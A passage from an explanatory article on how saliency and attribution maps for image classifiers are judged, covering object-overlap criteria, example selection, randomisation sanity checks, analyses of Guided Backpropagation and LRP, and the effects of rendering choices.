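Whether map A really lies more on the object depends on how the maps were made and drawn. For example, maps can differ in resolution because Grad-CAM usually explains only the final part of the network, while Integrated Gradients traces the output back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied attribution methods to the same layers, some apparent differences in quality essentially vanished.

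They also blurred the Integrated Gradients maps for VGG11, a convolutional network, using a filter 257 pixels wide on images 448 pixels wide. The blurred maps then placed more of their positive attribution in the right part of the image than Grad-CAM did. The two methods also tended more to do well and badly on the same images, with the rank correlation between their scores rising from 0.34 to 0.80. Blurring may be justified, because in this kind of network the contributions of single pixels add up to the logit apart from constant terms, so a region's total can mean more than one pixel's value. But if blurring accounts for most of the visible difference between two methods, that difference is weak evidence about which method explains the network better.

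Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The first two imply only that a faithful map will lie on the object, so an unfaithful map could lie there too. The edge detector in the earlier example traced handwritten digits neatly without using the network. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that randomisation tests have exposed a similar problem in real attribution methods, some of which produce visually appealing maps that fail to reflect the model's parameters.

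A neat map is strong evidence that a method is faithful only if unfaithful methods rarely produce neat maps. Suppose, as an invented example, that faithful maps fall on the object in 90 per cent of images. If unfaithful maps do so in only 10 per cent, one neat map multiplies the odds that the method is faithful by nine. If unfaithful maps do so in 80 per cent, because they trace edges and the object has most of the edges, one neat map multiplies the odds by only 1.125. Six neat maps in a row would then roughly double the odds, even if each image counted as independent evidence. A viewer therefore needs to know what maps from a bad method look like.

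### Is the noise false?

People tend to read scattered dots on the background as errors. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that this might be wrong, since nobody could tell in advance whether the noise reflects something true about how networks classify images. They wrote that pixels scattered seemingly at random might be central to a decision. In that case, SmoothGrad would remove correct information and its smoother maps would be worse.

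The SmoothGrad paper suggests that plain gradient maps look noisy because the derivatives fluctuate sharply. That wouldn't make the plain gradient false, because the model's response to tiny changes may really be erratic. SmoothGrad's average is probably more useful for most purposes, but a researcher studying the model's weakness to tiny, deliberately chosen changes may need the plain gradient.

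Kim and colleagues tried to refute the idea that the noise is truthful. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the result. The patch contained nothing useful for classification, and accuracy on the test images barely changed. The gradient maps were still non-zero on the patch. They concluded that such maps can be untruthful, but added that some noise may not come from irrelevant features.

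The experiment shows that a gradient map can highlight pixels that are irrelevant to the task. The map may still describe the network accurately, since a network can react to pixels that don't help it, so a reader can't treat every bright dot as evidence that the network found something useful there.

In the SmoothGrad paper, Smilkov and colleagues also found that training networks on images with added noise made the maps sharper, and that combining this training with SmoothGrad produced the most coherent maps. But training with noise produces a different network. A viewer who compares maps from networks trained with and without noise, and prefers the cleaner one, may be choosing between two models rather than between better and worse explanations of the same model.

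### Do maps on the object do better on other tests?

Murphy and Shrestha report scores for the object criterion and two others on the same network, ResNet-50. "On the object" is the share of positive attribution inside a human-drawn outline. The other two columns come from a test that removes or restores pixels in the order the map ranks them and measures the effect on the logit. One version ranks pixels by the size of their attribution, regardless of sign, and the other uses only positive values. Higher is better in every column.

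| Method | On the object | Pixel test, signs ignored | Pixel test, positive values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.488 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.518 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.567 | 0.165 | 0.020 |
| Guided IG | 0.579 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| Blur-IG | 0.566 | 0.199 | 0.085 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.614 | 0.177 | 0.100 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.596 | 0.196 | 0.234 |

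The plain gradient comes last in every column, so the object criterion has some value. But a different method comes first in each column. SmoothGrad beats Integrated Gradients on the object criterion and in the test that ignores signs, which fits the impression Smilkov and colleagues formed by eye in 2017. In the test that uses only positive values, Integrated Gradients does almost four times as well as SmoothGrad. Smilkov and colleagues had found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, but such pictures can't show SmoothGrad's weakness on positive values.

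*Playing the Network Backward* offers a cleaner comparison because it varies only one setting of one method. This setting, called "temperature", makes the maps sharper when it is low and more diffuse when it is high. On 565 test images and a vision transformer, the score for agreement with the object's outline fell steadily from 0.723 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.461 at 1. A pixel-removal score, for which lower is better, was best at 0.7 (6.97) and worst at 0.3 (7.64), so the setting whose maps best matched the outline was the least faithful of the eight by this measure. The paper's explanation is that sharper maps can leave out evidence that the network uses beyond the outline.

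Pixel-removal scores don't provide ground truth either. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from experiments in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* that existing evaluations carry implicit assumptions and don't compare saliency maps fairly. The disagreement between the columns still matters, because someone who judges maps only by how well they fit the object will sometimes pick a method that does worse on a direct test of the model.

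### Telling two classes apart

Class discriminativity assumes that the evidence for each class lies on that class's own object, although it seems a safer criterion because it compares two maps of the same photograph, with the same background. As a counterexample, Rao and colleagues combined photographs of two dogs of different species into one image and found that the features of one dog influenced the score for the other. A map for the first dog that also highlights the second may therefore be faithful.

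Kim and colleagues used a variant that doesn't require the viewer to know where in the image the evidence lies. They made an adversarial example, a copy of the image with changes too small for a person to notice that are meant to make the network predict a different class. Because the two images look the same, a method that merely redraws the photograph will produce nearly the same map for both. Maps from RectGrad, their own method, often differed greatly between the two images, and the researchers judged that only these maps fitted the class labels.

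In some cases no method's map changed much. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attack may have altered the network's internal responses only slightly. That is plausible, since an image near the boundary between two classes needs only a small change to cross it. But this explanation lets them count a changed map in RectGrad's favour without counting an unchanged map against it. The test would be stricter if they had first measured how much the internal responses changed and then predicted which maps should change.

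### What viewers can learn from the pictures

Some problems are visible without any assumption about what the model uses. Kim and colleagues noticed that RectGrad sometimes highlighted the border of an image. They traced this to the zeros that convolutional layers add around the edge, which can produce unusually strong responses there, and changed the method to ignore them. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches, and some of their maps show a grid along the cuts. *Playing the Network Backward* describes a way to average the grid out. In both cases the pattern follows the network's construction rather than the photograph's content, so a viewer has good reason to suspect an artefact.

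A comparison by eye can also suggest a hypothesis. Smilkov and colleagues saw that SmoothGrad helped most against plain backgrounds and proposed that noise may affect a network's response differently depending on the texture. Kim and colleagues compared gradient maps from successive layers side by side and saw background noise build up toward the input. They inferred that repeated multiplication makes small irrelevant gradients grow. Both explanations go beyond what the maps show and can be tested without them.

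Guided Backpropagation scored low for class discriminativity in 2017. Kim and colleagues cite later theoretical work which found that the method partly reconstructs the image, independently of the network's decision. The low score alone could not have established this, but it was a good reason to investigate the method.

### Choosing the images

A figure with six successes may show the method's usual behaviour or its six best results. If a new method gives the worse map on 70 per cent of images, it will still give the better map on about 60 out of 200, more than enough to fill a page. The chance that six randomly drawn images would all favour the new method is 0.3⁶, or less than one in a thousand.

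Random selection makes it possible to put a limit on the failure rate. If a method fails on a share $p$ of all images, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ random images is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For six images with no failures, the formula gives an upper bound of 39 per cent on the failure rate. A method that fails on 39 images out of 100 would show no failures in a random set of six about one time in twenty. The bound falls to 5.8 per cent for 50 images and 1.5 per cent for 200. Hand-picked images give no bound, however many there are, because the formula holds only if each failure was as likely to be chosen as each success.

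An upper bound of 1.5 per cent on the failure rate is the strongest result that 200 images could support. Smilkov and colleagues did not establish it, since they neither defined a failure nor said that all 200 maps were free of failures. Kim and colleagues published maps for 1,500 random ImageNet images, which could lower the bound to 0.2 per cent, but they too wrote only that the maps were "generally consistent" with their claims. To use the formula, researchers would have to define a failure before looking at the maps and then count the failures. The bound would also apply only to failures that a person can see, in images of the kind they sampled.

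### Tuning by eye

Researchers often choose a method's settings by looking at the maps it produces. Smilkov and colleagues illustrated the choice of SmoothGrad's noise level with five photographs of gazelles. They preferred levels that balanced sharpness against keeping the structure of the original image. That standard doesn't take the model into account, and a setting chosen because its map resembles the photograph will naturally do well when viewers later check whether the highlights fall on the object. Smilkov and colleagues also observed that the best level varies by image, which leaves room to adjust it for each one.

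The more settings a researcher tries, the more likely it is that one will look better by chance. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and each has a 10 per cent chance of looking clearly better than usual on a handful of images. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one setting looks clearly better is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. A researcher who keeps that setting and prints those images will show an improvement that doesn't exist.

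*Playing the Network Backward* reduces this risk in its numerical results. It searched 2,021 configurations across all methods, chose the settings on 50 images and then scored them once on 565 others. The older methods were tuned too, so the new one did not gain an advantage from tuning alone. The picture comparison is less protected, because five of its six images come from the 50 used for tuning, and it shows each adjustable method at the settings that scored best for agreement with the object's outline. The paper discloses both facts. Maps chosen this way can be expected to look good to a viewer who judges them by how well they fit the object.

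### Matching sparsity before comparing

A map with few coloured pixels looks more focused than one with many, even if both rank the important pixels in the same order. For example, if a ten-pixel image has attributions of 9, 8, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the object covers the pixels with 9 and 8, the object holds 17 of the 27 units of attribution, or 63 per cent. Setting the eight smaller values to zero raises that share to 100 per cent and makes the map look much better, although it adds no information.

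Kim and colleagues faced this problem with RectGrad, which removes small values by design. During the backward pass, it lets the gradient through a unit only if the unit's activation times the incoming gradient exceeds a threshold. In their comparison, they set the threshold at the 98th percentile of each layer, so only about 2 per cent of units passed on any gradient. Maps from other methods would have looked crowded next to RectGrad's if their small values had been left in.

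The RectGrad paper also shows the older methods' maps with all pixels below the 95th percentile removed, which leaves about 2,500 pixels in a 224 by 224 map. It uses the 95th percentile rather than the 98th because the 98th made the older maps slightly sparser than RectGrad's. The paper reports that RectGrad's maps still looked cleaner. This comparison is fairer than one with untreated maps, because the number of coloured pixels no longer explains the difference.

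Matching sparsity across methods doesn't determine how sparse the maps should be, and that choice affects what a viewer sees. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, RectGrad highlighted the butterfly and nearby flowers or grass when the threshold was between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and the spots on the wings when it was above the 95th. Kim and colleagues think that the plants may help the network recognise the butterfly and that the spots may matter most. If so, comparing maps at high sparsity hides the network's use of the plants equally for every method, and a viewer who prefers clean backgrounds won't notice that the plants are missing.

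### Aggregating maps with AggAtt

Rao and colleagues developed AggAtt to replace a few chosen examples with a summary of a whole dataset. It works as follows:

1. For each map, compute a localisation score, the share of positive attribution that falls in the target region:

$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution inside the target region}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole image}}$$

2. Sort all of a method's maps from the highest score to the lowest.
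3. Divide them into bins at the 2nd, 5th, 50th, 95th and 98th percentiles.
4. Average the maps in each bin, pixel by pixel, and print one average map per bin.

Rao and colleagues used 2,000 maps per method, so the six bins hold 40, 60, 900, 900, 60 and 40 maps. They made the outer bins small because most methods behaved similarly on most images and differed at the extremes. A reader can quickly see how a method does at its best, in the middle and at its worst. Beside the averages, Rao and colleagues print individual maps from the best and worst bins, taking the map at the median position in each bin to avoid hand-picking examples.

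The worst bins showed that every method displayed did poorly on some inputs. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM, for instance, sometimes highlighted areas outside the target region that contained features typical of the class. Rao and colleagues did not simply call these highlights errors, because the network might have used those features. AggAtt thus removes the bias in choosing examples but still assumes that a good map highlights the expected region.

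Sorting each method's maps separately also means that a column of the figure may show different images for each method. The worst bin for Grad-CAM, for example, may contain different images from the worst bin for gradient times input. Readers can see how bad each method gets, but not which of the two does better on a given photograph.

The averaging works only if the target region is in the same place in every image. Rao and colleagues ensured this by arranging photographs in two-by-two grids and always explaining the class in the top left cell. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, so the results may not carry over to photographs it classifies less confidently. In ordinary photographs the object can be anywhere and of any size, so an average of 40 maps would be a blur even if each map fitted its object exactly. Researchers who have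 outlines of the objects could still sort maps of ordinary photographs by localisation score and print the median example from each bin, but they would have to leave out the averages.

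## Maps that look right but depend little on the model

An attribution map can take its outlines from the photograph, most simply when the method multiplies by the input. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the gradient is 2 at each. The gradient map is flat, but gradient times input gives 0.2, 0.2, 1.8 and 1.8, with a sharp edge where the photograph has one.

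Gradient times input can never highlight a pixel whose value is zero, because the product is zero whatever the gradient is. Black is zero in MNIST, so these maps are blank except on the strokes of the digit. The empty middle of a 0 may help a network tell it from an 8, but the map can't show that. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 instead, the map leaves mid-grey pixels blank. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also leaves black pixels blank, as it did with the killer whale.

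The borrowed edge can be legitimate, because in a weighted sum a bright pixel contributes more than a dark one with the same weight. But a viewer can't tell from a sharp outline whether the network responds to the edge or multiplying by the input put it there. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the maps and makes them similar regardless of the model's parameters.

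Methods that hide parts of the image can also copy its edges into their maps. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimate each region's effect by hiding many combinations of regions, often divide a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Every pixel in a patch gets the same score, so the map follows the photograph's contours. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that after replacing two networks' weights with random numbers, the edges in these maps still correlated at about 0.86 with those in the original maps. The maps' ranking of the pixels changed much more.

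### Randomising the weights and the labels

It is hard to tell by eye when a map's outlines come from the image rather than the model, so researchers test for this by changing the model and keeping the image the same. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights produced maps much like those of trained networks, both to the eye and by numerical measures. The researchers expanded this short paper into *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which describes two tests.

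The weight test works as follows:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue in this way until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Randomising Inception v3, the ImageNet network from the SmoothGrad comparison, took 17 stages. The experiments also covered small networks for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. A variant of the test randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. Randomising weights destroys the network's ability to classify, so a map that explains the classification should change.

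The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. Training continued until the network had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, but it did no better than chance on new images. A map that depends on what the model learned about digits should differ between this network and one trained on the true labels.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares maps by eye and with these measures:

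- Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. The paper computes it once with the signs of the attributions and once with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows at the same position in both maps.
- The third measure describes each block of a map by the directions of its edges, in a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), and correlates the descriptions of the two maps.

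As a calibration, the paper compared gradient maps for 50 images with random noise. All the measures were within 0.002 of zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weight test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed when the later layers were random. In a bird photograph example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the plain gradient map changed greatly. SmoothGrad's map also changed enough to pass, but it came to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. The bird's outline stayed visible throughout in the gradient times input map.

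Some methods also gave similar maps for a network trained on true labels and one trained on shuffled labels. Multiplying by the input partly explains this. The black pixels in an image of a digit stay at zero whichever labels the network learned, so both maps show the shape of the digit.

### The resemblance to an edge detector

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* prints attribution maps beside the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps look strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. The paper also reports that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still looked much the same after everything in an image except its edges was blacked out.

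A single convolutional layer can produce this effect without multiplication by the input. For example, six pixels have the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. A filter multiplies each pixel by −2 and adds the pixel to its right, and a ReLU sets negative results to zero. The filter's result is negative on the flat stretches and −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 at the edge. If the network's output is the sum of the ReLU values, the gradient is −2 and 1 at the two pixels beside the edge and 0 everywhere else.

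The gradient map therefore shows the edge, even though the network was never trained. The map is also correct, since this network's output depends only on the edge. An untrained network can respond to the structure of an image, which complicates the weight test because a faithful method may correctly show edges both before and after the weights are randomized.

### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

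In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out what Guided Backpropagation does in a small network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer that computes the class logits. Each filter is applied to small patches of the image and is active on a patch if its weighted sum of the patch's pixel values is positive.

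For the plain gradient, each active filter contributes its own weights, multiplied by the weight $V$ that links it to the chosen class. Guided Backpropagation does the same but drops every filter with a negative $V$. An invented patch of two pixels with the values (2, 0) shows the difference. Suppose the network has four filters, each present in two copies, and the copies have $V$ = 1 and $V$ = −1:

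| Filter | Weighted sum on the patch | Plain gradient, both copies | Guided Backpropagation, both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2, active | (1, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | 2, active | (1, −1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | −2, inactive | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | −2, inactive | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Total | | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

A filter is active only if it points roughly the same way as the patch, so in Guided Backpropagation the active filters add up to something that resembles the patch. In the plain gradient, by contrast, positive and negative values of $V$ cancel. Guided Backpropagation still gives a total of (2, 0) for a second class with the opposite values of $V$, so the map is the same for both classes.

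With many random filters the cancellation is less tidy, and the plain gradient looks like noise. For Guided Backpropagation, Nie and colleagues proved that the map for class $k$ approaches the image $x$, up to scaling:

$$s_k^{\mathrm{GBP}}(x) \approx x$$

The class does not appear on the right-hand side of the approximation. The approximation improves with the number of filters, and small patches need fewer. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of 1,000 are enough to keep the estimation error below 0.1.

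Convolution matters here because it keeps the patches small. Guided Backpropagation produced noise on a network with 4,096 hidden units, each connected to the whole image. Even with 70,000 such units and a much smaller image, the map was worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

With a trained network, Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the image. The network's filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the lower layers of VGG-16, an ImageNet network, and left the upper layers random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more background disappeared. Once all of them had trained weights, doing the same for the final dense layers made almost no difference. So the map's clean background comes from training, but hardly at all from the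 layers that turn visual features into a choice of class.

For trained networks the theory is less complete. It assumes that backpropagating from any unit in the first dense layer gives nearly the same picture, and Nie and colleagues support this by showing that two randomly chosen units have similar weight histograms. Their experiments are stronger evidence. On 10,000 ImageNet images, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much less with Guided Backpropagation than with the plain gradient. They also made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda that led VGG-16 to classify it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

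### Rules that forget the class

Several other methods send modified signals back through the network, and many of them fail for a different mathematical reason. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied a rule, used by Deep Taylor decomposition and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), that passes back only positive contributions. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends to push every signal in the same direction.

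Two classes and a two-by-two matrix are enough to see this. Suppose the signal for "cat" starts as (1, 0), the signal for "dog" starts as (0, 1), and each layer multiplies the signal by

$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer the signals are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After three they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and after five they differ only in the third decimal place. In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank 1, so it turns every starting signal into a multiple of one fixed vector. The choice of class can then change only the size or sign of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes differences in size.

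Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images, comparing each map for the correct class with a map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge in this way, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP maps for the two animals were almost identical. DeepLIFT did not converge because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

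This proof doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, because setting negative signals to zero makes the backward pass non-linear. Sixt and colleagues say that it fails differently and refer to Nie and colleagues' analysis. They also found that RectGrad, which filters the backward signal too, was insensitive to the later layers. This weakens the case for RectGrad from the adversarial examples described earlier, because an adversarial change to the image can alter the early layers' responses, and therefore the map, even if the map ignores the layers that make the final choice.

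Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in the code behind the 2018 results kept the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers were random. The main finding stands, because their corrected test still showed no change when only the last layer was random. But the bug may explain why a figure in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows virtually the same Guided Backpropagation maps of a child's X-ray for a trained network and a completely random one. Nie and colleagues saw clear differences between trained and random networks, and the random network's maps reproduced every fine detail of the image.

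Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed these problems earlier because there is no ground truth, which makes it easy to blame an odd map on the network. Standard image collections also tend to show one kind of object per photograph, so viewers have no second class to compare.

### Signs and blank pixels

*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) replies to the first, shorter paper by Adebayo and colleagues. It covers only MNIST and Integrated Gradients, a method Sundararajan co-invented. It argues that two choices in the analysis made the maps appear insensitive to the model.

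Including pixels that are zero by construction inflates the rank correlation between two maps. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels get zero attribution from any network, so they tie for last place in both maps. Suppose two ten-pixel maps are zero at the same eight pixels, and at the other two, one map has the values 1 and 2 and the other has 2 and 1. The rank correlation over all ten pixels is 0.98, although the maps rank the only two pixels that can differ in opposite order.

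When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. They traced the remaining correlation to multiplication by the input, because multiplying the same digits by two unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424.

The other choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included. Parts of an 8 that counted for the class in the trained network counted against it in a random one, and a map of absolute values can't show this reversal. The total attribution also shrank towards zero, as completeness implies when the class score collapses, but stretching each picture to the full range of brightness hides this.

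The correction is convincing for the numbers but helps less with pictures, because many published maps show absolute values, and in those a viewer would see much the same digit before and after randomisation. Whether Integrated Gradients passes therefore depends on how the map is drawn. Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the original analysis didn't show the maps to be untrustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues say that their expanded paper addresses these concerns, and it reports rank correlations both with and without signs.

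### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the usual tasks make trained and random networks look alike. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks and could not be used to judge the method.

In causal terms, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the model learns and which images the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network should differ from a random network's map:

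- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps looked clearly different from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the addition, both with 99 per cent accuracy. The maps highlighted the object that each network needed.
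- They put two small photographs in one image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After training, the maps highlighted the espresso alone. For a random network they highlighted both.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that it gives no reason to prefer either method and may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

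Their evidence consists of example maps, but it does show that Guided Backpropagation isn't independent of the model. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutional layers remove parts of the image. It doesn't answer the objection that the method ignores the choice of class, because the maps highlighting the digit and the added shape came from two separately trained networks. For the classifier that confused huskies with wolves, a Guided Backpropagation map might show that the network responds to snow, but probably not whether the snow counts towards "wolf" or "husky".

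Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the checks on text classifiers and found that the conclusions about images don't apply directly to text.

### Ranking methods by how much their maps change

Some researchers went beyond pass or fail and ranked methods by how much the map changed, treating a larger change as better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped develop LRP, which does badly on the weight test, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their arguments can be checked independently of that interest.

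They began with two tests that contradict each other. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. However, the gradient methods do better than Guided Backpropagation on the weight test.

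One reason for the mismatch is that the weight test rewards noise. For two windows $A$ and $B$, part of the SSIM formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two windows, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. A method that draws random numbers has an expected covariance of zero. With variances of 1 and $C_2$ = 0.01, this part of the formula is then about 0.005, close to the best possible result. The random map contains no information about the model. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient can get a good score partly for the same reason.

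The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake or a patch of grass, no upper layer can, whatever its weights, so a faithful map should leave those areas blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and their new weights are random. Binder and colleagues proved that the weaker group then has no more than about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.

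Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the new logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, which was the right result because the network's output had barely changed either.

Like any test that replaces parts of an image, the blurring test can't show who is right. But the argument about noise doesn't depend on it. A method can always improve its score on the weight test by adding random numbers to its maps, so the score can't be used to measure quality.

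### Passing and failing

If a map barely changes when layers of the network are randomised, it can't explain what those layers contribute, provided that randomising them changed the output and that the similarity doesn't come from blank pixels or the similarity measure itself. For example, if Guided Backpropagation gives the same map with a random output layer, that map can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

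A map that depends little on the model may still be useful for another purpose. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets maps from modified backpropagation as the input information that a network uses, rather than as scores for the inputs. Sixt and colleagues also allow that such maps may be useful for brain scans used to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, where simple local features may be enough to predict the disease.

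Passing the test shows only that the map depends in some way on the weights that changed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. Random noise also meets it, so passing is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

A small modification can also make a method pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes gradient times input and LRP to take the gradients of all class logits into account, and sets pixels to zero when they appear irrelevant to the chosen class. Both methods then pass. Comparing classes may well make the maps more informative, but passing can't show that the remaining pixels are the right ones.

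### Revisions of the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two revisions meant to remove the reward for noise. The "smooth" version averages over noisy copies of the input. The "efficient" version replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of how much the map's complexity rises when all the weights are randomized. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents the same two revisions.

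Measuring complexity avoids the problems of similarity scores, but it may pass some methods that the original test was meant to reject. Guided Backpropagation reproduces every detail of the photograph when VGG-16 has random weights, and fewer details when it is trained. Its maps would presumably become more complex after randomisation, even though they barely depend on the class.

No single version of the randomisation test has replaced the original. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists versions that randomise the whole network at once, one layer at a time, or successive layers from the top or the bottom. Binder and colleagues suggested that starting from the bottom might be more informative, because it removes the strong early signals that otherwise persist. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and, citing Binder and colleagues' criticism, treats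 the result as a complementary diagnostic.

The verdict can depend heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the maps built into a vision transformer for medical images. After full randomisation, their cosine similarity with the original maps was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. But the top 10 per cent of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative. Cosine similarity can be high for smooth maps without negative values even when they rank the pixels in opposite orders. For example, it is 0.98 for the maps (10, 9, 8) and (8, 9, 10).

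A low overlap can be equally hard to interpret. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, and checks it by randomising the whole network on 100 ImageNet images. The correlation between the masks from before and after randomisation was 0.278, and their overlap (the area both masks select divided by the area either selects) was 0.042. Two unrelated masks that each cover a tenth of an image would overlap by about 0.053, so a reader can't interpret the 0.042 without knowing how large the masks are. The check rules out a pure edge detector, whose output wouldn't change. It can't show whether the maps depend on the final layers, because it randomises every layer at once.

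*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after. Under this score, a map whose signs all flip counts as unchanged. That is sensible for the methods Sixt and colleagues studied, where a random output layer sometimes only flipped the sign. For a method whose explanation depends on the signs, the score misses a real change. The paper also tests whether the map changes when the image's pixels are shuffled, but an edge detector would pass that test too.

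*GNN-VIEW* (2026) addresses borrowed structure more directly. It compares Integrated Gradients maps from a trained weather-forecasting network with maps from five versions whose weights were randomised with different seeds, and compares both sets with the input. If the random networks' maps follow the input closely, at least some of the visible pattern would appear without training. For its picture comparison, the paper shows the random network's map that correlates most strongly with the trained network's map, so readers see the hardest of the five cases to tell apart.

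## How colour, sign and clipping change what a map shows

Viewers see a rendering of an attribution map, not the numbers themselves. The rendering software typically combines the colour channels, keeps or drops the signs, clips extreme values, normalises the rest, assigns colours, smooths the result and lays it over the photograph. Researchers vary the order and often skip steps, and each step can hide information.

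Suppose six pixels have attributions of −6, −1, 0, 2, 3 and 40, where positive values count towards the class and negative values count against it. One value is far larger than the rest, as in many real maps. These six values are enough to show most of the effects of colour, sign and clipping.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, proposed four principles for rendering:

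- Graphical integrity: the picture keeps the proportions of the numbers, so a pixel with twice the attribution looks twice as bright.
- Coverage: a large share of the important features is visible.
- Morphological clarity: the highlighted shapes have a clear form and little clutter.
- Layer separation: the viewer can see both the map and the photograph.

No rendering can fully satisfy all four. Improving coverage, for example, usually reduces graphical integrity. Graphical integrity is hard to achieve exactly anyway, because people don't perceive brightness linearly.

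### Combining the colour channels

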